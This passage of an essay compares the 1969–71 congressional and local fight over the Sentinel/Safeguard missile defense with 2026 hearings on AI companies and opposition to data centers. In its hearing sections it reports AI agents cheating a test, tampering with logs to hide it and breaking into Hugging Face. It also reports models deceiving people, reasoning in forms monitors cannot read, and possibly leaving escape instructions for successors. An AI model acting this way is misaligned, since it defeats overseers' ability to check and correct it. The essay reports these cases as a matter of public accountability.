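Foster may have meant only that the radars and interceptors would work as designed, but the senators were likely to hear a broader claim. Even so, he was using the committee to justify the expansion, and its report did not support him on the main purpose. Fulbright put the full report in the *Congressional Record*, where anyone could compare it with Foster's testimony.

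### What made the questioning work

Fulbright and Gore were willing to embarrass the administration. Party loyalty only partly explains this. Both were Democrats and Nixon was a Republican, but the first hearings had dealt with a Democratic president's program. Fulbright's committee also wanted to protect its influence over foreign policy. The Armed Services Committee had known about the same program for longer but had never sought out its critics.

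The senators also kept returning to one program. After Packard failed to remember names in March 1969, Fulbright sent written questions, and a year later he was suspicious of Foster's account of expert support because Packard had been unable to back up his own. Packard's lapse would have meant little if the subcommittee had moved on to another subject in April.

The witnesses could contradict the officials without losing their livelihoods, although few were wholly independent of the government. Panofsky's laboratory ran on federal money, but he had a university post, knew the subject, and could say firsthand whether Packard had consulted him. Drell and Goldberger had read the secret report because they had helped produce it.

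Finally, Congress had to decide each year whether to pay for the next stage. The administration needed votes, so it kept sending officials to testify and could not simply ignore their bad answers. The upcoming vote also gave undecided senators a reason to listen.

Hearings were much better at checking simple factual claims than at settling disputed calculations. A senator could find out in two days whether Packard had consulted Panofsky, but he could not work out for himself how much blast a missile silo would withstand. Rathjens and Wohlstetter's argument about how many Minuteman missiles would survive an attack continued in a professional society until 1971.

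### Congress questions AI companies

Congress has heard from AI insiders for several years. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful models. In September 2024 the same subcommittee heard warnings from Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher. Senator Chuck Schumer's private "AI Insight Forums" drew more than 60 senators and led to a framework but no law, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026).

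After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, House Democrats wanted the heads of AI companies to testify under oath. They were in the minority, so they needed the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, to arrange it. In the meantime they sent OpenAI 23 questions, due August 24 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). In one, they asked whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. In September some House Democrats called on Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed safeguards (CBS News, 2026, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*).

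Senators also looked for information in private. Bernie Sanders planned a closed briefing for both parties on September 16 with Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). A senator may find it easier to ask a basic question without cameras. But unlike at Gore's hearings, nobody outside the room can compare a company's claims with what the experts said.

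The closest federal equivalent to those hearings was "Rogue AI", a hearing held on September 30 by a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. Hawley said he had invited Altman, who declined. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) gives the fullest account.

Chris Painter, the president of METR, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test that led to the attack. After working out how to cheat, the agents spent days trying to hide it, including by interfering with logs. He said that breaking into Hugging Face was "just an offshoot" of their much more ambitious effort to cheat. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, told the senators that researchers already saw models knowingly deceive people while pursuing other goals. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat,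 asked him how soon AI systems would communicate in a form people could not clearly interpret. Hobbhahn replied, "Minus 12 months", because researchers had already seen one OpenAI model reason in a form they could not fully understand. He said he knew of no reliable way to monitor such a model.

Other witnesses discussed legal remedies and attacks by people using AI. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, explained that criminal laws usually depend on proving intent, which is difficult when an autonomous agent did the damage. He wanted Congress to consider making companies liable for deaths, injuries and damage to critical infrastructure whether or not they had been careless. Hawley was already thinking along these lines and said, "if you break it, you pay for it". Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos described how someone had used AI to attack the water supplier of Monterrey, Mexico.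 The AI pointed the attacker to the network that controls the equipment and quickly tried thousands of passwords, but failed because the supplier had replaced its default passwords.

The senators disagreed more about China than about the incident. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that China would not pause if the United States did, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said policymakers faced two bad choices. Gallego doubted that a government that strictly controls the internet would let AI agents operate unchecked. The witnesses were experts on AI systems, law and industrial security, so none of them could settle the question. The witnesses before Gore's subcommittee could at least explain how a Chinese missile designer would respond to Safeguard.

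Altman's absence also meant that nobody from OpenAI was there to explain why METR got only six days, or to make a claim that Painter could correct. Packard, by contrast, had to appear. Painter could describe OpenAI's agents, and Kokotajlo could complain that OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents. He compared this to investigating a death at Jurassic Park without being able to ask about the other dinosaurs that had escaped.

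Other House committees have addressed different aspects of AI. *Effective AI governance doesn't slow innovation, AI expert tells House panel* (Revell, 2026) reports on a September hearing about AI governance, held ahead of a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping. The witnesses at the hearing included Miriam Vogel of the nonprofit EqualAI, who cited simulations in which ordinary uses of AI agents grew into crises. *Defend, Detect, Disclose* (House Oversight Committee, 2026) covers the response to AI-enabled cyber incidents. On December 1, a House Science subcommittee held a hearing on how AI "is improving American lives" (House Science Committee, *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing*, 2026).

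An AI company that gives one committee a weak answer may never face the same members again. AI also has nothing quite like Safeguard, a single program whose budget request came before Congress every year. A committee could make up for this by choosing a narrow subject, such as OpenAI's tests of its models' hacking ability, and calling the same witnesses back every few months.

The majority party in Congress chooses the hearings and can issue subpoenas. Democrats take over the majority in January 2027, according to *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026). Trump has called fears about AI a "hoax" and in September signed an agreement with AI companies on voluntary safety steps. A Democratic chairman would have the same sort of motive to test that agreement as Fulbright had to test Nixon's review.

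### Ten hours in New York

On October 5, 2026, the New York City Council brought the companies and their critics into the same hearing, which Congress had not managed to do since the Hugging Face attack. All 51 members sat together for the first time since 2022. According to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* (2026), the session lasted just over ten hours and had 106 speakers.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to appear before the New York City Council after the office of its speaker, Julie Menin, warned of subpoenas, and Meta had already accepted (*Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, The Straits Times, 2026). The council advertised the hearing as the companies' first public testimony under oath since the recent incidents. SpaceX's AI division did not answer its invitation and stayed away even after the council subpoenaed it, and Menin said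 she would go to court (Stan, *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*, 2026).

Coxon testified voluntarily and in person a month after resigning from Anthropic. He said he thought humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path. He also said that AI now wrote most of the companies' code "and people do not check it that carefully anymore", and that in his last work at Anthropic he had been trying to automate himself. Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, testified remotely under subpoena. A subpoena can help a former employee, since a company will find it harder to sue someone over answers the law required.

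The companies sent staff rather than their chief executives. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told the council that Anthropic welcomed "smart regulation" and that cities and states had a role. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, shared the council's commitment to developing the technology safely. Shane Cahill spoke for Meta and Alice Friend for Google; both work on AI policy.

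Menin asked each of them to quantify the risk of the worst catastrophe. Dwyer said she did not know and did not think it mattered whether the chance was 1, 10 or 20 percent, because none of these was "remotely acceptable". She said OpenAI should not train a model unless it could make "an extremely strong case" that people could keep it under control. Menin called the answer "flippant at best" (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*).

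Dwyer had a point about the number. If she had said 3 percent, council members could not have checked the figure or learned much from it about what OpenAI was doing. Her statement about an extremely strong case is much more useful, because a legislator could ask for the written case for a particular model, the date OpenAI finished it, and the names of everyone outside the company who had read it before training began, and could then call those people.

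As New York City's public advocate, an elected watchdog, Jumaane Williams asked the companies which safeguard they would oppose most strongly and why, because he thought lawmakers should aim for that one (NYC Public Advocate (2026)). A company might not answer honestly, but anyone could later compare its answer with its lobbying.

The council was considering ten bills on AI when it held the hearing, so members could use the testimony. In that respect the hearing was closer to the ABM hearings than most of what Congress has done. But Gore's Senate colleagues could refuse to pay for Safeguard, while a city council cannot stop a company from training a model in another state.

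### Who can play Panofsky's part

Packard cited Panofsky because he needed support from someone outside the Pentagon. An AI company's witness often doesn't need outside support. Graham runs the team that tests Anthropic's models, so he can speak as an expert himself, much as Foster could speak for the Pentagon's engineers. If Graham says the tests were thorough, he doesn't have to cite an outside expert whom legislators could then question, so they have to find someone else who knows enough to contradict him.

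Turner came closest in New York. He told the council that before Google signed a contract with the Pentagon, he had sent Demis Hassabis, then the chief executive of Google DeepMind, 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures. Hassabis passed them to two senior policy executives "who never finished evaluating it", Turner said, and Google signed in the meantime, according to Gioino. If this is right, Google gave its own researcher's advice about as little consideration as Packard gave Panofsky's. Turner could testify to this from memory, without revealing how any model worked. But it is one man's account of a decision he opposed, and a committee would also want to hear from the two executives. He also can't speak to contracts Google signed after he left.

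Outside evaluators have more recent knowledge. Only two months after the attack, Painter could tell senators what METR's investigators had found at OpenAI. But METR needs the companies' permission to do this work, and an evaluator who expects to ask for access again has a reason to soften any criticism. An agreement between a company and an evaluator could allow the evaluator to answer a legislature's questions without showing the company the answers first. Drell and Goldberger had no such promise, but they were able to object because they were professors whose careers did not depend on Foster's next committee.

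Government evaluators don't have to sell their services to the companies. Britain's AI Security Institute found unauthorized attacks in its own tests and published the findings, and Anthropic then confirmed its model's part. The institute's records of those tests are a better basis for questioning a company than a former employee's recollection. An American committee could invite the institute's staff to testify but could not compel them to come. If an American evaluator belonged to the executive branch, a president who wanted to protect the companies could ask its staff to keep quiet, as Nixon asked PSAC. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring the evaluator to send its findings to committees of both houses and the White House at the same time.

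Academics can testify on some questions without inside access to AI companies. Ohm did not need OpenAI's records to explain why laws about intent fit AI agents badly. A computer scientist can judge whether a company's written safety case follows from its evidence, but would need to see the safety case first. Because Congress already had the Pentagon's description of Safeguard, Panofsky could work out for himself why it would fail. A committee questioning an AI company would have to demand the equivalent, the company's safety case, before the hearing.

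## Local opposition: missile sites and data centers

Village boards outside Chicago were voting on the Sentinel system three months before Gore's subcommittee heard its first witness. Their votes did not legally bind the Army, but it soon moved its planned site to another suburb. Today the local disputes are over data centers, which house the computers that train and run AI models. Companies need zoning approval and permits to build them, so local officials often have more formal power over a data center than those boards had over a missile base.

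### The Argonne physicists against the Army

In late October 1968, John Erskine, a physicist at Argonne National Laboratory, read in his community newspaper that the Army would put Sentinel missiles at one of two sites in Chicago's western suburbs. An Army engineer assured readers that the missiles would not be noisy. Erskine belonged to Argonne's lunchtime arms control group, which spent the next two weeks preparing. He and the group's leader, David Inglis, then called friends at newspapers and television stations.

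On November 15, Chicagoans woke to two-inch headlines about "A-Missile Sites in Western Suburbs". *Stopping Sentinel* notes that the story came from the physicists, whereas an Army press release would have tried to calm people about living near hydrogen bombs. People called Erskine all evening to ask how they could help. Over the following weeks the group gave more than a dozen television interviews, wrote a position paper and visited editors, mayors and members of Congress.

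The Army was considering the town dump in Westchester for its missiles. On December 3 Erskine and his colleague John Schiffer spoke at a special village meeting, which the Army had declined to attend. All but about 25 of the nearly 400 people there raised their hands against the site, and the village board unanimously opposed it too. The same day another Argonne physicist, George Stanford, described the effects of an accidental explosion to the executive committee of the DuPage County Board, which then opposed missile sites anywhere in the Chicago area. On December 12 the Army announced that it would use an abandoned antiaircraft missile base near Libertyville, north of the city.

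Libertyville was more conservative, and its mayor thought it wiser to trust the military than to try to learn enough to decide for himself. Clarence Pontius, supervisor of the township that included the base, had seen the Argonne scientists on television and complained that they "made flat statements and didn't back them up". He wanted to hear more from the Army.

This time the Army sent top officials from Washington. John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, and Lieutenant General Alfred Starbird, who managed Sentinel, gave a public briefing on December 19. The physicists sat in the audience and handed out leaflets. When someone invited the two officials to debate the physicists, Foster and Starbird said they had to leave for Washington at once, so the physicists talked to the residents and reporters who stayed. Within days Pontius was repeating the physicists' arguments to the local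 newspapers.

The Army then sent a team of officers and a public relations man to answer the scientists at meetings around Lake County, but gave up after about a month. In January a citizens' group sued to stop construction, and a federal judge warned the Army not to begin before he ruled.

Ten people from Argonne made at least one speech against the ABM. One of them, Stanford, spoke or debated at least thirty times. Several used their vacations and spent hundreds of dollars of their own on travel and telephone calls. *Stopping Sentinel* gives the scientists the most credit for ending the program, and there is good evidence that they changed opinion beyond Chicago. The Defense Department studied newspaper editorials across the country and found that papers that had supported Sentinel began to oppose it when the Chicago protests started.

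### Seattle and Reading

In Seattle, the scientists helped a campaign led by the mayor's office. The Army wanted to put a missile site at Fort Lawton, an old base inside the city that Seattle had planned to turn into a park. By the fall of 1968, the opponents included the local Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, and the Junior Chamber of Commerce. Even Senator Henry Jackson conceded that the Army could perhaps find another location, and in December he helped persuade it to move the site to Bainbridge Island in Puget Sound. Residents there objected too, including Thomas Pelly, a Republican congressman who usually favored a strong military.

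Near Boston, where construction had already begun, residents organized the opposition themselves because the politically active scientists were too busy traveling to Washington. One town set aside $2,500 to study the base's likely effects on it. When the Army scheduled a briefing in Reading, Massachusetts, for late January 1969, a citizens' committee gathered a crowd of more than 2,000 and brought its own experts, including Jerome Wiesner and George Rathjens. Patrick Friel, until recently a senior Army research official, attended and wrote to Foster the next morning that these people were well informed and "would not accept weak answers". He thought Congress might have to cancel the system if the rest of the country reacted the same way.

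Senator Edward Kennedy responded to the meeting by asking Laird to stop the deployment until he had reviewed it. Mendel Rivers, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, wrote to ask Laird what he intended to do. Senator Charles Percy of Illinois was getting 750 to 1,000 letters a week about the ABM, nearly all of them against it. Chet Holifield, chairman of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, had doubts as well, and one of the proposed sites was half a mile from his house in a Los Angeles suburb.

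### A 400-mile missile in a suburb

Even a layperson could see that the Army's plan to put the base close to Chicago was odd. The base would have only Spartan missiles, which had a range of about 400 miles, and none of the short-range Sprints that might have explained the location. Starbird and Foster nevertheless insisted at their December briefing that the base had to be as near to Chicago as possible to protect the city from China.

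Within weeks, the Army's own expert, Colonel Robert Marshall, contradicted them. Questioned by Congressman Sidney Yates of Illinois at a hearing in Chicago, Marshall conceded that a Spartan missile at an unused air base in Wisconsin, which Yates put about 125 miles to the north, would protect the city just as well. Yates reported the exchange to a House subcommittee on January 15, 1969, in the briefing that the House Committee on Appropriations published as *Sentinel Anti-Ballistic Missile System* (1969).

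The question about distance also led to a strategic question, whether the Pentagon was planning a heavier defense. Foster had admitted at the December briefing that Sentinel might "thicken" into a defense against Soviet missiles, and Erskine told reporters that the Army had "let the cat out of the bag". Three months later, while defending Sentinel's replacement, Laird told senators that Sentinel could have served that purpose.

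But the argument was only against where the missiles would go. Robert Sikes, who chaired the House briefing, asked Yates whether he would support Sentinel if the Army moved the sites away from population centers. Yates had voted against the ABM the year before and still thought it premature, but he replied that he would be "much more inclined to support the program".

### The accident argument

Most of the scientists who campaigned against Sentinel thought the arms race was much more dangerous than an accident at a missile site. They talked about accidents anyway because, as Inglis put it, the subject could "wake people up". The public had been largely silent about nuclear weapons for more than twenty years, but the Sentinel missiles were going to be near people's homes.

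Starbird had said publicly, "There cannot be an accidental nuclear explosion." The physicists answered with the government's own handbook on nuclear weapons, which said that "there is always a possibility" of one. They added that ABM warheads were especially hard to make safe because they had to be ready to fire at a moment's notice.

In Washington, Yates pointed out that the Defense Department's own leaflets called the likelihood of a nuclear explosion in an accident "essentially nil", which was less absolute than Starbird's answer. The physicist Ralph Lapp had written that when a nuclear bomb fell near Goldsboro, North Carolina, the fall triggered five of its six safety devices. Starbird disputed this, so Yates had the committee's staff ask the Air Force. The published record doesn't include the Air Force's answer, only a note that security officials had deleted the information.

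Yates also recalled an accident in May 1958, when eight conventionally armed antiaircraft missiles blew up at a base in New Jersey and killed at least nine men. The mayor of nearby Middletown said the Army had assured him that no such accident would ever happen. Two of Yates's colleagues were less worried than he was. Elford Cederberg shared his concern about the sites but thought he was asking for a guarantee that nobody could give. Burt Talcott said that politicians sometimes "feed the fear of our citizens".

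The scientists' factual claims were mostly honest. Calvin Trillin, who followed them around Lake County for *The New Yorker*, reported that an Argonne speaker would call an explosion possible but extremely unlikely, and then say it could kill between 150,000 and two million people, depending on the wind. Their leaflet mapped the sixty square miles that a warhead would flatten and burn. The map probably frightened people more than the low odds reassured them. The scientists' suggestion that an accident might be as likely as a missile attack on Chicago had less support, because nobody could estimate either chance with any confidence.

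The risk of an accidental explosion was a good reason to move the base away from the city but a poor reason to cancel the ABM. Suppose, for illustration, that an explosion had a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year and would kill 500,000 people. That averages half a death a year, which a country might well accept for a defense that could save millions. But it had no reason to accept even that if the same missiles could be based in rural Wisconsin and still protect Chicago. The physicists would have misled people if they had let them think the accident risk was a strong reason to cancel the ABM. The safest course was to explain their other objections at the same meetings, as the Seattle scientists did.

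### What the suburbs won

In March 1969, Nixon moved the missile sites away from the cities but continued the program. Many of the scientists considered this a hollow victory. They feared that without opposition from nearby residents, it would be easier to win support for an expensive and unnecessary system.

*Stopping Sentinel* concludes that they underrated what they had done. It largely credits the suburban revolt with preventing the heavy defense against Soviet missiles that McNamara had warned about. It also suggests that the opposition's greatest strength may have been its geographic spread, because members of Congress from many places heard the same complaint about one program. When Safeguard came up for a vote, many of them already had a reason to examine it.

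### Data centers in 2025 and 2026

Companies are building data centers so large that the industry calls them "hyperscale", and neighbors object to their demands for water, electricity and land as well as the noise. Most of the national figures on this opposition come from Gallup, Reuters, the research group Data Center Watch, the Atlantic Council and The Information. Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026), Shah (2026), in *Community Backlash to AI Data Centers Is Growing Across the U.S*, and Internet Policy Review's *The earthly limits of data centre resistance* report these:

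| Measure | Figure | Who produced it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans who oppose an AI data center in their area | 71 percent, 48 percent strongly | Gallup, 2026 | How many would do anything about it |
| Americans comfortable with one nearby | 14 percent | Reuters, June 2026 | How many of the others are merely unsure |
| American projects blocked or stalled in 2025 | 48, worth $156 billion | Data Center Watch | How many later went ahead |
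| Major projects delayed or canceled in January to March 2026 | 75, worth more than $130 billion | Atlantic Council | How much of this was due to local opposition, which was only one cause |
| Cities, towns and counties with bans or moratoriums | More than 300 by July 2026 | The Information | How many of them a company had wanted to build in |

Polls show broad opposition to data centers. In Gallup's poll, Republicans, Democrats and independents all opposed them, and fewer respondents, 53 percent, opposed living near a nuclear power plant. Opponents of data centers held 142 protests in 42 states on July 18, 2026. The dollar figures are a weaker measure of how much the movement has stopped, because they combine canceled projects with delayed ones and rely on the values that developers announced.

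Seattle, where the mayor had fought Sentinel, became the largest American city with a data center moratorium after residents sent its council more than 96,000 emails. On July 14, 2026, New York became the first state with a moratorium, after Maine's governor had vetoed a similar measure. New York's legislature had already passed a one-year moratorium, but Governor Kathy Hochul acted on her own, according to Hughes (2026), *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*. Her executive order pauses state environmental permits for new hyperscale centers for up to a year. The order halted $10 billion of development, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). Business groups told Hughes and Chayes (2026), in *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York State*, that the pause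 would hurt the state.

Hochul spoke of utility bills, water and noise, according to King (2026), in *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*. None of these reasons concerned what the computers would be used for. Her announcement, in WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers Launched by Governor*, says the state will use the year to write rules that protect electricity customers and promises a framework to help towns get millions of dollars from new development. A company that meets the new terms could presumably then build without making its models any safer.

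### Projects that moved, changed or went ahead

Campaigners won one of their clearest victories in Zeewolde, a Dutch town of about 22,000 people. In 2021 Meta proposed a data center there that would have used at least twice as much electricity as the town. Officials had negotiated for two years without revealing the company's name. The council approved the project in December 2021, but Meta also needed state-owned land. Opponents won a majority in the next local elections, the Dutch Senate blocked the sale of the land, and Meta gave up in July 2022. The Netherlands later limited the largest data centers to two sites. Like the American government in 1969, the Dutch government kept the technology and moved it to places where fewer people would object.

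Google made a different sort of concession in Uruguay. Campaigners went to court in 2022 to get water-use figures for its planned data center, and learned that it would take two million gallons of drinking water a day from a supply already under severe strain. Google made the project smaller, dropped water cooling and built it. The campaigners used a precise and relevant fact, much as the Argonne physicists used Spartan's range, and they got a real improvement. But a company that can fix the problem its neighbors complain about can usually keep its project.

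Some companies had to concede little. Officials in Saline Township, Michigan, voted to reject a data center backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued the town of 3,000 people and got a settlement that let them build, according to *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026). In Coweta County, Georgia, more than 8,000 people joined a Facebook group against a 4.9-million-square-foot data center. The county board still approved it three to two, citing its long-term financial benefits, and opponents went to court.

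A national government can also take the decision away from local councils. After objectors delayed an Apple data center in Athenry, Ireland, until the company abandoned it in 2018, the Irish government passed legislation to route large applications around the councils. Building around Dublin paused in 2021 only because the electricity grid operator feared blackouts and stopped connecting new centers. Campaigners had no law to defend when that restriction lapsed in December 2025.

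These cases suggest that local opposition still works much as it did in 1968, but that AI companies have more ways around it than the Army did. The Army had one program and no competitors. If a town turns away an AI company, the company can look for another town, and a rival may already be building elsewhere.

### Which arguments make people act

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, tried to measure the gap between worrying about AI and doing something about it. In a trial in March 2026, it randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read different arguments about harms from AI. The eleven arguments covered harms such as environmental damage, lost jobs, biased algorithms, surveillance and human extinction. The lab registered its plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick the most convenient result afterward. It measured how willing people were to act and gave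 them a real petition for AI regulation, which more than a quarter signed.

Environmental harm ranked first and extinction last. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder new to AI safety, gives some of the scores: 100 for the environment, 58 for jobs, 38 for harm to relationships and 14 for extinction. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more willing to act on harms that were already happening or that affected others they felt responsible for.

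The order of the arguments is more informative than their scores. The top argument's score of exactly 100 suggests a relative scale. If so, extinction's score of 14 does not mean that it moved one-seventh as many people. The finding about anger is weaker than the rest because the lab could randomly assign what people read but not how they felt. A signature is also a smaller commitment than spending a month of evenings at village meetings.

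Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) had already tested messages on 1,063 people, with partly different results. Jobs and children mobilized people most, while existential risk, the subject many AI safety advocates care about most, again came last. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth and cannot easily see their own place in a story about extinction. Since the two studies got different results for jobs, an organizer should be wary of treating any one subject as the best.

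The result may not apply directly to American data centers in late 2026. The participants were British, although the lab had also planned American experiments, according to its funding proposal in Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. The trial also came before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July and before attention to AI risk surged in September, so people might find loss of control more concrete now. The proposal lists the Climate Emergency Fund among the lab's recent supporters, and according to Waging Nonviolence, groups campaigning on data centers and AI have received over a third of that fund's grants in 2026. The finding is therefore convenient for one of the lab's funders. This does not make it wrong, but an independent replication would be useful.

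*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* finds the same pattern outside the trial. PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its largest protest yet, in London in February 2026. A petition against one data center in a small Pennsylvania town got more than 1,800 signatures, and the project did not go ahead. The essay makes too much of this comparison, because signing a petition takes far less effort than going to a march. The crowds at local meetings are better evidence, since some towns have had to hold these meetings outdoors to fit everyone in.

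### Should AI safety advocates join?

Advocates of an alliance believe data centers give ordinary people their greatest power over AI companies. Waging Nonviolence points out that each one needs a planning application, a zoning decision, a water permit and the support of elected officials. An opinion article in The Guardian (2026) argued that people could use this power to demand safety rules, and pointed to a bill for a national moratorium from Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* recommends that the public make the issue impossible to ignore while experts draft the rules. It also argues that the testing, incident reporting and oversight won in fights over narrower harms would partly meet the needs of frontier AI governance, though it calls this its least proven claim.

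Andy Masley, a writer who is worried about advanced AI, has spent much of the past two years correcting what he sees as false claims about data centers and the environment. He thinks the backlash is neutral or somewhat harmful for AI safety, though he is unsure. One reason is that most opponents are angry about data centers themselves. When a poll by the news site Heatmap let people explain their opposition in their own words, very few gave reasons resembling AI safety researchers' concerns.

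Masley also doubts that local bans slow AI down. Centers that train models mostly need power and empty land, so a company can build them elsewhere. He cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, even if companies built none of the blocked centers in other states. Masley says companies train frontier models at perhaps a dozen campuses, and he knows of no ban that has affected one. Bans on other centers could make AI slower and more expensive for the public while companies keep training models.

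The sums support him. Schneier and Sanders put American companies' spending on data center infrastructure in 2026 at about $750 billion. The $10 billion of construction halted in New York is little more than 1 percent of that, and the companies would probably have spent it over several years. Schneier and Sanders add that opponents seem to do best against early projects that might never have been built anyway, while the developers of well-financed projects such as Saline's can usually outlast them. If so, the centers that matter most to AI safety may also be the hardest to stop.

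A national moratorium would answer part of this objection. Masley makes an exception for one combined with strong export controls, since companies could otherwise build abroad, where American law has less reach. But nobody has shown that hundreds of local bans amount to a national one. The missile campaign did not face this problem in 1969, because members of Congress who heard from their constituents could act on a single program.

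Another worry is that voters will accept a ban on data centers in place of rules for AI models. Masley fears that a politician who supports a moratorium will look tougher on the companies than one who wants to regulate dangerous models, and that further legislation will then seem unnecessary. Schneier and Sanders make a similar complaint, though they start from very different views. They think the companies can tolerate losing many data center fights, and may even prefer those fights to a debate about their wealth and political influence. Schneier and Sanders also dismiss much of the argument over "AI safety" as marketing by rival companies, so they would not want safety advocates to take over the movement.

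Party politics could also spoil the alliance. Opposition to data centers currently crosses party lines, which makes it attractive to a movement that wants bipartisan bills. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* warns that if AI safety becomes one party's cause, the other will turn against it. An advocate who joins a local fight has little control over which candidates take up the cause or what else they stand for.

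The dispute over water is the nearest equivalent to the accident argument. According to Shah, the largest centers can use up to five million gallons a day, as much as a city of 50,000 people. Masley replies that popular coverage often misleads about how such centers affect their neighbors. One influential headline suggested that a data center's water use had dried up people's taps, but the article was about the building's construction. He says AI safety advocates have not, to his knowledge, spread the bad statistics, and he wants them to stay out of it.

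An advocate can take that advice and still oppose a particular data center. The Argonne physicists chose a subject that mattered less to them than the arms race, but they got their facts from the government's handbook and admitted that an explosion was very unlikely. AI researchers could apply the same standard by citing a project's own water permit and saying openly that their main concern is what the company will train there. They might lose some of their audience. But if the company switched to a cooling system that used no water, they would still have a reason to object, and nobody could accuse them of inventing it because they had already stated it.

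### AI researchers at the zoning board

It is hard to find an AI researcher who has done what Erskine did in Chicago. Waging Nonviolence's examples of local organizers include farmers in Oregon, a beauty salon worker in Maryland, and teachers, parents and information technology workers in North Carolina, but no AI researchers. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes AI safety as a field that has worked mostly behind the scenes in companies, government and think tanks, though some advocates have recently tried methods closer to those of climate campaigners. Some researchers have probably gone to local meetings without press coverage, but there is little sign of an organized group like the one at Argonne.

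One reason may be that AI researchers and people who live near data centers worry about different things. Nuclear physicists could explain what a warhead would do to Libertyville, which was what people there wanted to know. Someone who trains AI models has no special knowledge of aquifers or electricity prices. Residents would do better to ask a hydrologist or a power engineer, and a famous AI researcher who talked about water would be relying on a reputation earned in another subject.

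AI researchers could still help with questions that residents have trouble answering alone. Developers often use shell companies and confidentiality agreements to keep details from the public. A researcher might be able to tell from a project's size and equipment whether a company meant to train frontier models there or only run existing ones. Researchers could also explain which of the company's safety commitments apply to models in training. Near Chicago, the physicists often helped most by spotting an evasive answer and telling reporters why it was wrong.

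University researchers are better placed to do this than people at frontier AI companies. The Argonne physicists worked for the government, but their laboratory did no military research and none of them built ABMs, so they could use their vacations to campaign against them. An OpenAI employee who spoke against the Saline project would be opposing a data center their employer was backing.

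## Who can stop the project: public budgets and private investment

The federal government was Safeguard's only customer, and it could spend only what Congress gave it. Every year, Congress had to pass one bill to authorize the program and another to appropriate money for it, which gave opponents a new chance to stop it. They lost the main votes on the Senate floor, but by 1971 Congress had approved only four of the twelve sites Nixon had proposed.

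No legislature votes each year on whether OpenAI may train its next model. Anyone who wants to stop or slow that work needs another way to do it, and most of the options are still proposals.

### The Senate votes of 1969 to 1971

In 1969 the Nixon administration asked Congress to approve only the first two Safeguard sites, in Montana and North Dakota, and planned to ask for more once it had shown that the technology worked. According to *Stopping Sentinel*, Laird told senators who doubted the technology would work, "let us deploy phase I and find out".

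Four days before Nixon announced the plan, his adviser Bryce Harlow estimated that the Senate would reject it by 58 to 42. According to Spinardi, Nixon then lobbied senators himself and told his staff to work only on those they had a chance of persuading. By August the Senate was almost evenly split.

The Senate voted on August 6. Margaret Chase Smith, a Maine Republican, first proposed to cut all of Safeguard's money, including its research funds, and lost by 89 to 11. During a short recess, she and Albert Gore worked out a compromise that would stop Safeguard but let the Pentagon spend the $759 million on research into other missile defenses. The senators split 50 to 50, and Vice President Agnew voted against the amendment. Baucom points out that a tie defeats an amendment under Senate rules, so Safeguard would have survived without Agnew's famous vote. The opponents then tried an older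 amendment by John Sherman Cooper and Philip Hart, which would have blocked deployment but kept paying for research on Safeguard. Smith would not vote for it, and it lost by 51 to 49.

One more senator would have carried the compromise. Safeguard might still have survived, because the House approved it by about three to one and the two chambers would have had to settle their differences.

In February 1970 the administration asked for a third site, in Missouri, and for preliminary work on five more. Many senators were angry because the administration had promised to show first that the system worked. Witnesses told the Senate Armed Services Committee that nobody had answered their technical objections from the year before. They added that China had still not tested a missile that could reach the United States, three years after McNamara had cited that threat as the reason to hurry. In June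 1970 the committee refused four sites meant chiefly for defense against China but approved two more beside Minuteman fields.

Cooper and Hart tried in August to remove the $322 million for those two sites as well. Gerard Smith, who was negotiating with the Soviet Union over strategic weapons, had written a message calling the expansion important to the talks, and the White House showed it to undecided senators. Baucom thinks the message swayed at least two of them, Thomas McIntyre and James Pearson. The amendment lost 52 to 47, and would still have lost 50 to 49 if both had voted for it.

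In 1971 the administration asked for the option of defending Washington, D.C., in place of one of the four approved sites. The committee refused that too, saying that the program had slipped by almost a year and the Army was not ready to build more.

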